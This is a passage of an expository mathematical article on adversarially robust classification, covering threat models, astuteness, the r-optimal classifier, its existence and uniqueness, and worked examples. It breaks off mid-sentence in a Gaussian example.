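# Maximally robust classifiers at a fixed perturbation radius, and pruning training data to approximate them

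## Perturbations, robustness radius and astuteness

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image or an email, one label from a fixed list. Learning algorithms build classifiers from labelled examples. A classifier that does very well on new data can still fail on inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose. Researchers had found this weakness in spam filters by 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed it in neural networks. After a change too small for the eye to notice, a network labelled a picture of a school bus "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples, as Gourdeau (2023) recounts in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

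If an attacker can move any input by at most a distance r, the r-optimal classifier is the one that stays correct under attack on the largest possible share of inputs. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) introduced this name, but much of the literature, including Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), uses "adversarial Bayes classifier". Finding this classifier exactly requires knowing the data distribution, which is unknown in practice. Yang and colleagues proposed approximating it by adversarial pruning, which deletes as few training points as possible so that no two points of different classes remain close together, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. Both ideas depend on which changes the attacker can make and what it means for a classifier to count as robust.

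### The adversary

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) considers an adversary that attacks at test time. The adversary knows the type of classifier, the training data and all the parameters, but cannot change them. It can replace an input x with any x′ within distance r, and the classifier receives only x′.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which the adversary plants or alters training examples. The two are easy to confuse here because adversarial pruning also changes the training set. In pruning, however, the defender deletes the points, and they need not be corrupt.

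Assuming full knowledge gives the attacker more than many real attackers have, since they can only send queries to a system and see its answers, a setting known as black-box. NIST gives the main reason for studying the stronger, white-box attacker: it tests a system against the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. They also give a reason unrelated to security. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a search for the worst case may find it directly.

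### Distances and balls

The set of points within distance r of x is the ball of radius r around x, written B(x, r). Its shape depends on the metric, meaning the rule for measuring distance. Two metrics dominate the literature:

$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}, \qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-x'_i|.$$

The ℓ2 metric is straight-line distance, so in the plane a ball of radius r is a disc. The ℓ∞ metric is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a square with sides of length 2r. For an image, an ℓ∞ limit of r means the adversary may change every pixel at once, each by up to r.

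A radius means very little without its metric, because the gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations of the same radius grows with the number of coordinates. For example, suppose r = 0.1 and the input is a 28 by 28 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift all 784 pixels by 0.1, a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 adversary can shift one pixel by 0.1, or all of them by about 0.0036.

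The ℓ∞ distance does not suit binary data. If every feature is either 0 or 1, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart, whether they differ in one feature or in all of them. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by first converting such data to continuous features. Carlini and colleagues suggest using ℓ0 instead, which counts the changed features.

A real attacker doesn't have to stay inside any ball, either. Someone disguising malware can alter the program as much as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the norm ball as a convenient formal game for basic research but warns that it "is not the real game". His example is a network for handwritten digits that had withstood several months of public scrutiny. Attackers could break it by switching to the ℓ1 ball, which limits the total size of the changes. Carlini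 and colleagues accept that the norm-ball threat model is highly limited, but they defend studying it because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That seems right, but it gives more support to findings that a classifier is vulnerable than to findings that one is robust.

### Robustness radius and astuteness

The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest point that f labels differently:

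$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\,d(x,x') : f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

The true label does not appear in this formula. A classifier can have a large robustness radius at an input that it gets wrong.

Only a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same label, can have a robustness radius of at least r at every point of the space. Suppose, for example, that the space is a line and f gives two of its points different labels. If we move from one point to the other in steps shorter than r, some step must cross from one label to another, and the robustness radius there is below r. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for robustness only at inputs that the data distribution produces, and define the robustness of f at radius r as the share of such inputs with ρ(f, x) ≥ r.

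Even so, the constant classifier still scores 100%. The remedy is to require correctness as well. The astuteness of f at radius r is the probability that f is correct on a random example (x, y) and keeps that label throughout the ball:

$$\mathrm{ast}_r(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for all } x'\in B(x,r)\big].$$

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) uses this form. At r = 0 the ball contains only x, so astuteness is ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues write the condition as f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r. The two conditions can differ when the nearest point that f labels differently from x is at distance exactly r, but this rarely matters outside proofs.

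A small example shows how accuracy, robustness and astuteness differ. Inputs are numbers on a line, and the classifier predicts 1 for x ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. Its robustness radius at x is the distance from x to 5. There are eight equally likely data points, and the adversary has r = 1.

| Input | True label | Prediction | Robustness radius | Correct | Robust | Astute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
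| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Accuracy is 7/8, robustness 6/8 and astuteness 5/8. The input 3 counts towards robustness because the classifier gives the same label across the whole ball, although that label is wrong. The inputs 4.6 and 5.5 count towards accuracy but not robustness, because the adversary can push either of them over the threshold.

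Replacing the threshold with a classifier that always predicts 0 raises robustness to 8/8 but lowers accuracy to 4/8. The constant classifier is therefore better if judged by robustness alone, but its astuteness is 4/8, compared with 5/8 for the threshold classifier.

That ranking depends on r, though. The constant classifier's astuteness is 4/8 at any radius, while the threshold classifier's falls as r grows. The two are equal at r = 2.5, and at r = 3.5 the threshold classifier's astuteness is only 2/8, so a classifier that ignores its input can be the better choice against a strong enough adversary.

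One minus astuteness is the robust error, or adversarial risk. It equals the ordinary error plus the probability that the classifier is correct on x but changes its answer somewhere in the ball. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) use this identity in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. In the example the two terms are 1/8 and 2/8, so the robust error is 3/8.

The robustness radius is easy to find for a threshold on a line, but not for most classifiers. Wang and colleagues note that astuteness, unlike accuracy, cannot be measured from a test set alone. An attack that succeeds at distance s proves that the robustness radius is at most s, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one might have succeeded. Experiments that rely on attacks therefore tend to overestimate robustness, unless the attack is guaranteed to find the nearest point that the classifier labels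 differently.

### The other definition of robust error

Astuteness compares the prediction at the perturbed point x′ with the true label of the original x. One could instead compare it with the true label of x′ itself. Write c(x) for the true label, assuming that every point has one. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give the two versions of robust error these names:

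$$\text{constant in the ball:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x'\in B(x,r): f(x')\neq c(x)\big],$$

$$\text{exact in the ball:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x'\in B(x,r): f(x')\neq c(x')\big].$$

The constant-in-the-ball version of adversarial risk is one minus astuteness. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call it corrupted-instance risk and call the exact version error-region risk. They show that the two are equal whenever the true label is constant throughout each ball.

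Parity is an example where exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball error differ as much as possible. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, all equally likely, and let the true label be 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. The adversary may flip one bit, which always changes the true label. A classifier that computes parity perfectly has an exact-in-the-ball error of 0, since it is correct on every string, but a constant-in-the-ball error of 1, since the adversary can always make its answer differ from the original label. The classifier that always predicts 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball error of 1/2, but its exact-in-the-ball error is 1, because every string either has label 1 or is one flip away from a string that does.

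Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the exact version is the sounder foundation, and Diochnos and colleagues also use it as their default. It is hard to check in practice because doing so requires the true label at every point the adversary could reach, and a data set supplies labels only at the points it contains. The constant version needs only the label of x, and it still makes sense when the label is partly random and no function c exists. It is also more widely used, according to Gourdeau. The r-optimal classifier and adversarial pruning both build on it.

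That choice assumes that r is small enough for the true label not to change inside the ball, which may hold for some inputs and fail for others. One consequence, which Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, is that even a Bayes optimal classifier can have positive robust error, and an error of zero is possible only if the classes lie at least 2r apart.

### The Bayes optimal classifier

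Labels are often uncertain even with full knowledge of the distribution. Two patients with identical test results may have different diagnoses. With labels 0 and 1, the standard way to express this is the label probability

$$\eta(x)=\Pr(y=1\mid x).$$

The Bayes optimal classifier predicts 1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. If η(x) = 0.7, it predicts 1 and is right 70% of the time at that x. No classifier has higher accuracy, because accuracy is an average over inputs and the label chosen at one input does not affect the score at any other. Picking the likelier label at each input therefore maximizes this average.

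With an adversary, the label at each point can no longer be chosen separately. The label that f gives to x′ affects whether f withstands attack at each input within r of x′, so the best label for x′ alone can make f fail at nearby inputs. The classifier with the highest accuracy therefore need not have the highest astuteness.

Zhang and colleagues show how far the two goals remain connected. Let E₀ be the amount by which the ordinary error of f exceeds the Bayes optimal error, and let B be the probability that f uses both labels somewhere in the ball around a random input. Let Eᵣ be the amount by which the robust error of f exceeds the ordinary Bayes optimal error. Then, for every classifier and every distribution,

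$$\tfrac12\,(E_0+B)\;\le\;E_r\;\le\;E_0+B.$$

The upper bound follows from splitting robust error into two parts, since B includes every input at which f is correct but can be made to change its answer. For the lower bound, we subtract from E₀ + B the probability that f is already wrong at an input counted in B. This probability is at most half of E₀ + B, because f is wrong at most half the time where it agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier, and where it disagrees, the additional error is already part of E₀. So a classifier with a large excess must either be inaccurate or have a decision boundary close to much of the data.

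### Nearest neighbours, kernels, histograms and trees

Adversarial pruning is meant for non-parametric classifiers, whose prediction at an input depends on the training points near it. These classifiers usually work best on dense data with few dimensions. The descriptions below are for two classes unless otherwise stated.

**k-nearest neighbours** finds the k training points closest to the input and predicts the most common label among them. With k = 1 it copies the label of the closest point, so one stray example determines the prediction for every input closer to it than to any other training point.

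**Kernel rules** classify an input x by a weighted vote over all training points. The weight of point xᵢ is proportional to K(d(x, xᵢ)/h), where d is the distance, K is typically a decreasing function, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

**Histograms** divide the space into cubes and give each input the majority label of the training points in its cube. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse a version that starts from one large cube and keeps splitting any cube that holds more than a set number of training points. A cube with no training points gets a default label.

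**Decision trees** apply a sequence of tests, usually checking whether one feature exceeds a threshold. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf that holds a prediction. The leaves divide the space into boxes, much as a histogram does, but the training algorithm normally uses the labels to choose where to cut.

**Random forests** combine many decision trees, each grown with some randomness in the data or features it uses. Every tree scores each class, and the forest predicts the class with the highest total score.

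## The classifier that maximises astuteness at radius r

Since labels cannot be chosen point by point under attack, Yang and colleagues define the best classifier through whole regions of the input space.

### The definition

The definition has two steps. The first chooses a region S_j for each class j, where the classifier is to predict j and keep predicting it under attack. Regions of different classes must be more than 2r apart. Subject to that, they should capture as much correctly labelled probability as possible:

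$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_C}\;\sum_{j=1}^{C}\int_{S_j}\Pr(y=j\mid x)\,d\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to } d(u,v)>2r \text{ for all } u\in S_j,\ v\in S_k,\ j\neq k.$$

Here C is the number of classes and μ is the distribution of inputs. The integral over S_j is the probability that a random example falls in S_j and has label j. A region S_j may be empty.

The second step extends the labels so that the r-optimal classifier predicts j at every point within r of S_j. No point receives two labels this way, because if a point were within r of both u and v, then u and v would be at most 2r apart. Points further than r from every region can have any label.

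Yang and colleagues write "at least 2r" in the constraint, but if two regions were exactly 2r apart, a point halfway between them would need both labels. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use "more than 2r", which fits a definition of astuteness whose balls include their edges. Both versions assume that a best choice of regions exists. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for this.

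In the eight-point example from the previous section, with r = 1, the inputs 2 and 3 have different labels and are within 2r of each other, so the regions can include only one of them. The same is true of 4.6 and 5.5, so no choice of regions can include more than six of the eight points.

One choice that captures six points puts 0, 1, 2 and 4.6 in the region for label 0, and 7 and 8 in the region for label 1. The closest points across the two regions, 4.6 and 7, are 2.4 apart. A threshold at 5.8 agrees with the extended labels. It has higher astuteness than the original threshold at 5 (6/8 versus 5/8) but lower accuracy (6/8 versus 7/8).

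### Why no classifier does better

The proof compares an arbitrary classifier f with the best choice of regions. Let R_j(f) be the set of inputs where f predicts j throughout the ball:

$$R_j(f)=\{x : f(x')=j \text{ for all } x'\in B(x,r)\}.$$

An input outside all of these sets adds nothing to astuteness, because the adversary can change the prediction there. At an input inside R_j(f), the classifier succeeds exactly when the true label is j. Astuteness is therefore an integral over the robust regions:

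$$\mathrm{ast}_r(f)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\int_{R_j(f)}\Pr(y=j\mid x)\,d\mu(x).$$

This is the quantity the definition maximizes, with R_j(f) in place of S_j. We still need to check that the robust regions of f satisfy the distance constraint.

If u is in R_j(f) and v is in R_k(f), where j and k are different labels, then the classifier predicts j at every point within r of u and k at every point within r of v. If u and v were at most 2r apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, and the classifier would have to predict both j and k there. It predicts only one label at each point, so u and v must be more than 2r apart.

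The robust regions of any classifier are therefore one of the choices in the maximization, so no classifier's astuteness can exceed the maximum. The r-optimal classifier reaches the maximum because it predicts j throughout the ball around every point of the best region for j, so its robust regions contain the best regions. This containment is enough for the proof. The labels of the leftover points can make the robust regions larger than the best regions, so the two need not be equal, although Yang and colleagues state that they are.

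The line-segment argument requires a point halfway between u and v. Pydi and Jog call this the midpoint property. Every normed vector space has it, so it holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It fails in a space where any two different points are exactly 1 apart. If r = 0.6 in such a space, each ball contains only its centre, so a classifier can be robust at two points with different labels even though they are less than 2r = 1.2 apart. The constraint should then be that the balls around points with different labels do not overlap.

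The proof also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same input the same label. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that with two classes some deterministic classifier is always optimal, so the assumption makes no difference. With three classes, random labels can help. Suppose three equally likely points, one from each class, form a triangle, and their radius-r balls overlap in pairs but have no region common to all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the points, so its astuteness is at most 1/3. A classifier that chooses between the two labels in each overlap by tossing a fair coin is right at least half the time on every point, as long as the adversary cannot predict the coin.

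Much of the literature describes the same optimum through the set A of points that a two-class classifier labels 1. Pydi and Jog, for example, expand A and its complement by r, so an example with label 0 counts as an error if it is within r of A, and an example with label 1 does if it is within r of the complement. Minimizing the total probability of these errors over all sets A is equivalent to choosing the best robust regions. The robust region for label 1 is A without the points within r of its complement.

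### Radius zero and larger radii

At r = 0 each ball is a single point, so the constraint requires only that the regions not overlap. An input x in S_j contributes in proportion to Pr(y = j | x), so the best choice puts each x in the region of its most likely label, which gives the Bayes optimal classifier.

The strict inequality matters when r = 0, because any two sets are at least distance 0 apart. If the constraint were "at least 2r", every region could be the whole space there, and the maximum would be 1 even when no classifier is perfect.

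Larger radii rule out more choices of regions, so the best possible astuteness never rises as r grows. It also never falls below the share of the most common class, because a constant classifier can always make that class's region the whole space and leave the others empty.

### A distribution on which the Bayes optimal classifier fails completely

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use an oscillating distribution to show how far apart the Bayes optimal and r-optimal classifiers can be. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the probability of label 1 rises and falls in a wave. Their published formula, 1/2 + sin(4πx/r), ranges from −1/2 to 3/2 and so cannot be a probability. Halving the wave fixes this without moving the points where it crosses 1/2:

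$$\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\!\Big(\frac{4\pi x}{r}\Big).$$

Suppose also that r is at most 1 and that [0, 1] contains a whole number of periods. Each period has length r/2, so the Bayes optimal classifier changes its label every r/4. For example, if r = 0.1, there are 20 periods and the label changes every 0.025.

The accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier is the average of the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82. Its astuteness is 0 because the adversary can always reach both labels. Even at the ends of [0, 1], the part of the ball inside the interval has length at least r and contains two full periods. A classifier that always predicts 1 has an accuracy of 1/2, and no attack can change its prediction, so its astuteness is also 1/2.

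To show that 1/2 is the maximum, suppose both labels have non-empty regions. Let K be the number of times the label changes from left to right. Each change needs a gap of more than 2r. Filling holes between neighbouring pieces with the same label cannot lower the total, so we can assume the regions consist of K + 1 intervals with a combined length of at most 1 − 2rK.

An interval of length ℓ contributes at most ℓ/2 + r/(4π). The first term is what a fair coin would give, and the second is the most that the interval can gain from the wave, which happens when it covers one more half-period in its favour than against it. Since K + 1 is at most 2K, the total satisfies

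$$\text{total}\;\le\;\frac{1-2rK}{2}+(K+1)\frac{r}{4\pi}\;\le\;\frac12-Kr\Big(1-\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big)\;\approx\;\frac12-0.84\,Kr.$$

Every change of label therefore lowers astuteness. At r = 0.1, a classifier with one change has astuteness of at most 0.416. Both constant classifiers reach 1/2, so both are r-optimal.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar choice to prove lower bounds on robust error. Where the more likely label changes within a short interval, a classifier can ignore the change and lose some accuracy, or follow it and become vulnerable on a stretch whose length is proportional to r. In the oscillating example, ignoring one half-period reduces accuracy by about 0.16r, much less than the 2r gap that each label change requires.

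The result depends on how quickly the wave oscillates relative to r. If its period is T instead of r/2, with T at least 4r, the Bayes optimal classifier has an astuteness of

$$\frac12-\frac{2r}{T}+\frac1\pi\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi r}{T}\Big),$$

ignoring small effects at the ends of [0, 1]. This exceeds 1/2 once T is more than about 8.5r. At T = 20r it is about 0.70, so following the wave is much better than ignoring it.

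For a fixed distribution, making r smaller has the same effect as lengthening the wave. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a general result of this kind for two classes. They assume that the Bayes optimal classifier has a smooth boundary and that the gap between the two class probabilities grows steadily on either side of it. Then, within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the regions of the r-optimal and Bayes optimal classifiers is at most proportional to r. If the boundary can have corners, the bound is proportional to √r instead. The Bayes optimal classifier can therefore fail completely only if the labels vary on a scale comparable to r or smaller, which seems much less likely when r is tiny.

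### What the definition gives up

Inputs in the gap between two regions add nothing to astuteness, however well the classifier labels them. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an example that makes the cost easy to calculate. Inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and label 1 has probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes optimal classifier changes its label at 0 and has an accuracy of 3/4. A share r of the data lies within r of that boundary, so its astuteness is

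$$\tfrac34(1-r).$$

This astuteness is 0.6 at r = 0.2 and falls to 1/2 at r = 1/3. It is the best possible up to that radius. Above it, a constant classifier is better, so the optimal classifier gets every input with one label wrong instead of losing astuteness on a band of inputs around the boundary.

The boundary can also move to any point between −r and r without changing the astuteness, even if the move lowers the accuracy. At r = 0.2, for example, moving it from 0 to 0.2 reduces the accuracy from 0.75 to 0.70.

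In the gap, the classifier must still use a region's label at every point within r of that region to protect the inputs inside it. The definition allows any label only at points further than r from every region.

Frank gives another example where these free labels affect accuracy. Label 1 makes up 90% of the data, spread evenly over the inputs between 1/4 and 1 away from zero. Label 0 makes up the other 10%, spread evenly from −1/4 to 1/4. At r = 1/8, one optimal choice puts all the label 1 data in the region for label 1 and leaves the region for label 0 empty. The classifier must then predict 1 at every input more than 1/8 from zero, but it can predict either label between −1/8 and 1/8. Predicting 1 there gives an accuracy of 0.90 and predicting 0 gives 0.95, while the astuteness is 0.90 either way. Giving free points their more likely label is a sensible default because it can improve accuracy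 without reducing astuteness.

Scoring every input as if the adversary will attack it loses more accuracy. In the oscillating example, the constant classifier is right half the time, with or without an attack. The Bayes optimal classifier is right 82% of the time without an attack and never right under one. If the adversary attacks a random share q of inputs, the Bayes optimal classifier is right on about 0.82(1 − q) of all inputs, so it beats the constant classifier when q is below about 39%. The r-optimal classifier is the best choice when attacks are certain or only the worst case matters, but it can be a poor choice when attacks are rare.

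Robustness beyond r also does not increase astuteness. An input counts the same whether the nearest change of label is just over r away or ten times as far. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, object that a single radius can be too large where the classes are close together and needlessly small where they are far apart.

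## Whether an optimum exists, whether it is unique and what it looks like

The assumption that a best choice of regions exists needs a proof, because the captured probability could get arbitrarily close to a value that no choice of regions reaches. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri note that the results of Yang and colleagues and of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not depend on this assumption.

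### Regions exactly 2r apart

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, −r with label 0 and r with label 1. If regions must be at least 2r apart, each point can have its own region, and the total is 1. But no classifier has an astuteness of 1, because the midpoint 0 would need both labels. If regions must be more than 2r apart, only one of the points can have a region, so the maximum is 1/2, which a constant classifier reaches.

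The strict version is easy to misapply when the classes are exactly 2r apart. It requires every pair of points from different regions to be more than 2r apart. Let r = 1, with label 0 spread evenly over [−2, −1] and label 1 over [1, 2]. The end points −1 and 1 are exactly 2r apart, so the regions can't include both, but leaving out −1 is enough to satisfy the definition. A single point has probability zero here, so the total is still 1.

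Suppose instead that the constraint applies to the gap between the regions, meaning the greatest lower bound of those distances. Leaving out one point does not widen the gap, so we must remove a strip of some width δ from the regions, which lowers the total to 1 − δ/2. Any δ above zero will do, so the total can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it, and there is no maximum.

Some papers avoid the clash at the midpoint by using open balls, which let the adversary move an input by any distance strictly less than r. The balls around −r and r then share no points, and "at least 2r" becomes the right constraint. But an open ball of radius zero is empty, so the definition no longer reduces to ordinary accuracy at r = 0.

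### Proofs of existence

Robust error is a probability, and only measurable sets have probabilities. Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels 1. The adversary can push an input into A if the input lies in the expansion of A, the union of all balls of radius r centred at points of A. Pydi and Jog show that with closed balls this expansion can fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family of measurable sets, even when A is a Borel set. They solve the problem in ordinary d-dimensional space by using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets.

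A simpler repair counts every input whose distance from A is at most r, but this includes some inputs that the adversary cannot move into A. If A is the open interval (0, 1), the input −r is at distance r from A, yet no move of length r takes it inside. No repair is needed with open balls, because a union of open balls is always open. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) uses open balls for this reason. None of this matters for a finite data set.

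*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the first general proof among these works that an optimal classifier exists. The proof covers two equally likely classes and requires that the set of points the adversary can reach from x be closed and non-empty, and that it not expand abruptly as x moves. Closed balls in d-dimensional space meet these conditions. The proof uses optimal transport duality to match the best classifier with an attack that forces at least the same error on every classifier.

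Awasthi, Frank and Mohri prove that an optimum exists for unequal classes and closed balls in any norm, provided at least one class has a density. They take a sequence of sets A₁, A₂, … whose robust errors approach the lowest possible value. The sets may not converge, but their expansions are unions of balls, and such unions have boundaries of zero volume. A subsequence of the expansions therefore converges except on a set of zero volume. This set also has zero probability for the class with a density, and a limit of the original sets then has the lowest robust error. The version published in 2021 lacked the density condition, covered fewer norms and contained two errors that the extended version corrects.

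Pydi and Jog treat the problem as a game between classifier and adversary. They prove that the game has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of classifier and attack in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The classifier in such a pair is optimal. Their result holds in d-dimensional space and in more general spaces with the midpoint property. For more than two classes, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives conditions under which an optimal classifier exists, provided the classifier may choose labels at random. Closed balls of fixed radius meet these conditions.

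### The optimum on a line

Frank shows that for inputs on a line, if both classes have densities, some optimal classifier divides the line into intervals all longer than 2r. In an interval of length 2r or less, at most the centre point is robust to perturbations of radius r, so merging the interval with its neighbours does not make the classifier worse.

The position of each boundary follows from a small calculation. Write p₀ and p₁ for the densities of examples with labels 0 and 1, each including the probability of its class. Suppose the classifier changes from 0 to 1 at a. It protects label 0 inputs to the left of a − r and label 1 inputs to the right of a + r. Moving a slightly to the right gains astuteness at a rate of p₀(a − r) and loses it at a rate of p₁(a + r). At an optimum with continuous densities the two must balance:

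$$p_0(a-r)=p_1(a+r).$$

At r = 0, this is the usual condition for a Bayes optimal boundary, where the two labels are equally likely. For larger r, it relates the densities at the two edges of the vulnerable band. The solutions are only candidates, so we still have to compare their robust errors with each other and with those of the constant classifiers.

Frank works through an example with inputs on [−1, 1] and densities

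$$p_0(x)=\tfrac16(1+x),\qquad p_1(x)=\tfrac13(1-x).$$

Label 1 is more common overall and is concentrated on the left, so the boundary b has label 1 on its left, and the condition becomes p₁(b − r) = p₀(b + r). Its solution is b = (1 + r)/3. The robust error is the probability of label 1 to the right of b − r plus the probability of label 0 to the left of b + r:

$$\tfrac16(1-b+r)^2+\tfrac1{12}(1+b+r)^2=\tfrac29(1+r)^2.$$

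Always predicting 1 has a robust error of 1/3 at any radius. The threshold has a lower robust error until (1 + r)² = 3/2, or r ≈ 0.225. As r grows from zero to this value, the optimal boundary moves from 0.333 to about 0.408. For larger r, the optimal classifier always predicts 1 and has no boundary.

More generally, Frank proves that the number of intervals with each label never increases as r grows, if the data fill a single interval and neither label is ever certain.

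### Uniqueness

Apart from a set of probability zero, two Bayes optimal classifiers can differ only where the labels are equally likely, and any mixture of their labels there is also optimal. Neither statement carries over to optimal classifiers under attack. For example, suppose a classifier always predicts 1, and we switch its label to 0 at every rational number. If the inputs have a density, this changes its predictions with probability zero. But every ball now contains both labels, so astuteness falls to zero.

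Frank therefore defines uniqueness up to degeneracy. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets that two optimal classifiers label 1. The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. In other words, changing the labels where the two classifiers disagree does not affect optimality. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

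One of Frank's examples from the previous section satisfies this definition and another does not. In the first, label 0 makes up 10% of the data and lies in the middle of the line. At r = 1/8, the points from −1/8 to 1/8 can have any labels, so there are infinitely many optimal classifiers, but the optimum is still unique up to degeneracy.

In the other example, the probability of label 1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero. At r = 0.2, thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 both have an astuteness of 0.6. If a classifier instead alternates finely between the two labels from −0.1 to 0.1, every input from −0.3 to 0.3 becomes vulnerable and astuteness falls to 0.525. The two thresholds are therefore different optima, and Frank shows that the optimum in this example is not unique at any positive radius. In the example with sloping densities, uniqueness fails only at r ≈ 0.225, where the threshold and the constant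 classifier tie.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* shows that, for inputs with a density, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on points where the two classes are equally likely. The jump example fails this condition. For r up to 1/3, every optimal attack moves label 1 inputs between 0 and 2r to the left by r, and label 0 inputs between −2r and 0 to the right by r. It also leaves the band from −r to r empty of label 1 inputs that began left of zero and label 0 inputs that began right of zero. Both classes then have a density of 3/8 throughout the band, so they are equally likely there. This form of uniqueness also determines whether adversarial training with a convex loss approaches the lowest robust error.

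If A₁ and A₂ are optimal, so are their union and intersection. The expansion of A₁ ∪ A₂ is the union of the two expansions, and the expansion of A₁ ∩ A₂ lies inside their intersection. The probabilities of a union and an intersection add up to those of the original two sets, so the expansions of A₁ ∪ A₂ and A₁ ∩ A₂ have at most the same total probability as those of A₁ and A₂. The same holds for the complements, so the robust errors of A₁ ∪ A₂ and A₁ ∩ A₂ add up to at most those of A₁ and A₂. Since A₁ and A₂ already attain the minimum error, their union and intersection must attain it too.

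There is also a smallest and a largest optimal set. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) obtains both from a single function, which acts as the label probability η under an optimal attack. The smallest set contains the points where this function is above 1/2, and the largest also includes those where it equals 1/2.

### More than two classes

Uniqueness results are weaker with three or more classes. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes if each class has a density and a connected support. Uniqueness of the classifier itself is proved only for two classes, and even then the classifier may not be unique if the best attack makes the two classes completely indistinguishable.

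Both theorems replace the fixed radius with a cost that grows smoothly and at an increasing rate with distance, such as (d/r)^p with p above 1. They do not apply to the r-optimal classifier, because a fixed radius corresponds to a cost that is zero up to r and infinite beyond it. A large p approximates this cost, but uniqueness at each finite p does not guarantee uniqueness in the limit.

Kim and Kwon explain their choice with three equally likely points, one from each class, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move each point by up to r = 1 in the ℓ1 metric, which adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates. Each pair of points is exactly 2 apart, and the balls of radius 1 around the three points all contain the origin. The adversary can move every input there, so the lowest possible robust error is 2/3.

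If the third point moves left even slightly, its ball no longer touches the others. A classifier can then be robust at that point and at one of the other two, so the minimum robust error drops to 1/3. The optimum is also not unique, because the classifier can assign either label or toss a coin in the overlap of the first two balls. A general theorem about fixed radii must therefore allow for optima that change abruptly when the data barely move.

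In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) also note that even a strictly convex loss need not have a unique solution at a fixed radius r, because predictions more than r away from all data do not affect any score. They suggest that a theory for several classes would need a notion like Frank's.

### Gaussian classes

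For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, we can find the optimum by finding a classifier and an attack with the same error. Suppose the classes are equally likely and have variance 1, with mean 1 for label 1 and mean −1 for label 0. A threshold at zero protects label 1 inputs that are at least r. It fails on label 1 with probability Q(1 − r), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. By symmetry, the failure probability is the same for label 0.

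Now let the adversary move every label 1 input left by r and every label 0 input right by r, where r is at most 1. The classes become Gaussians with means 1 − r and −(1 − r). Even a classifier that knows about this attack has an error of at least Q(1 − r), because that is the ordinary Bayes error for the shifted classes. The threshold reaches this bound, so it is optimal:

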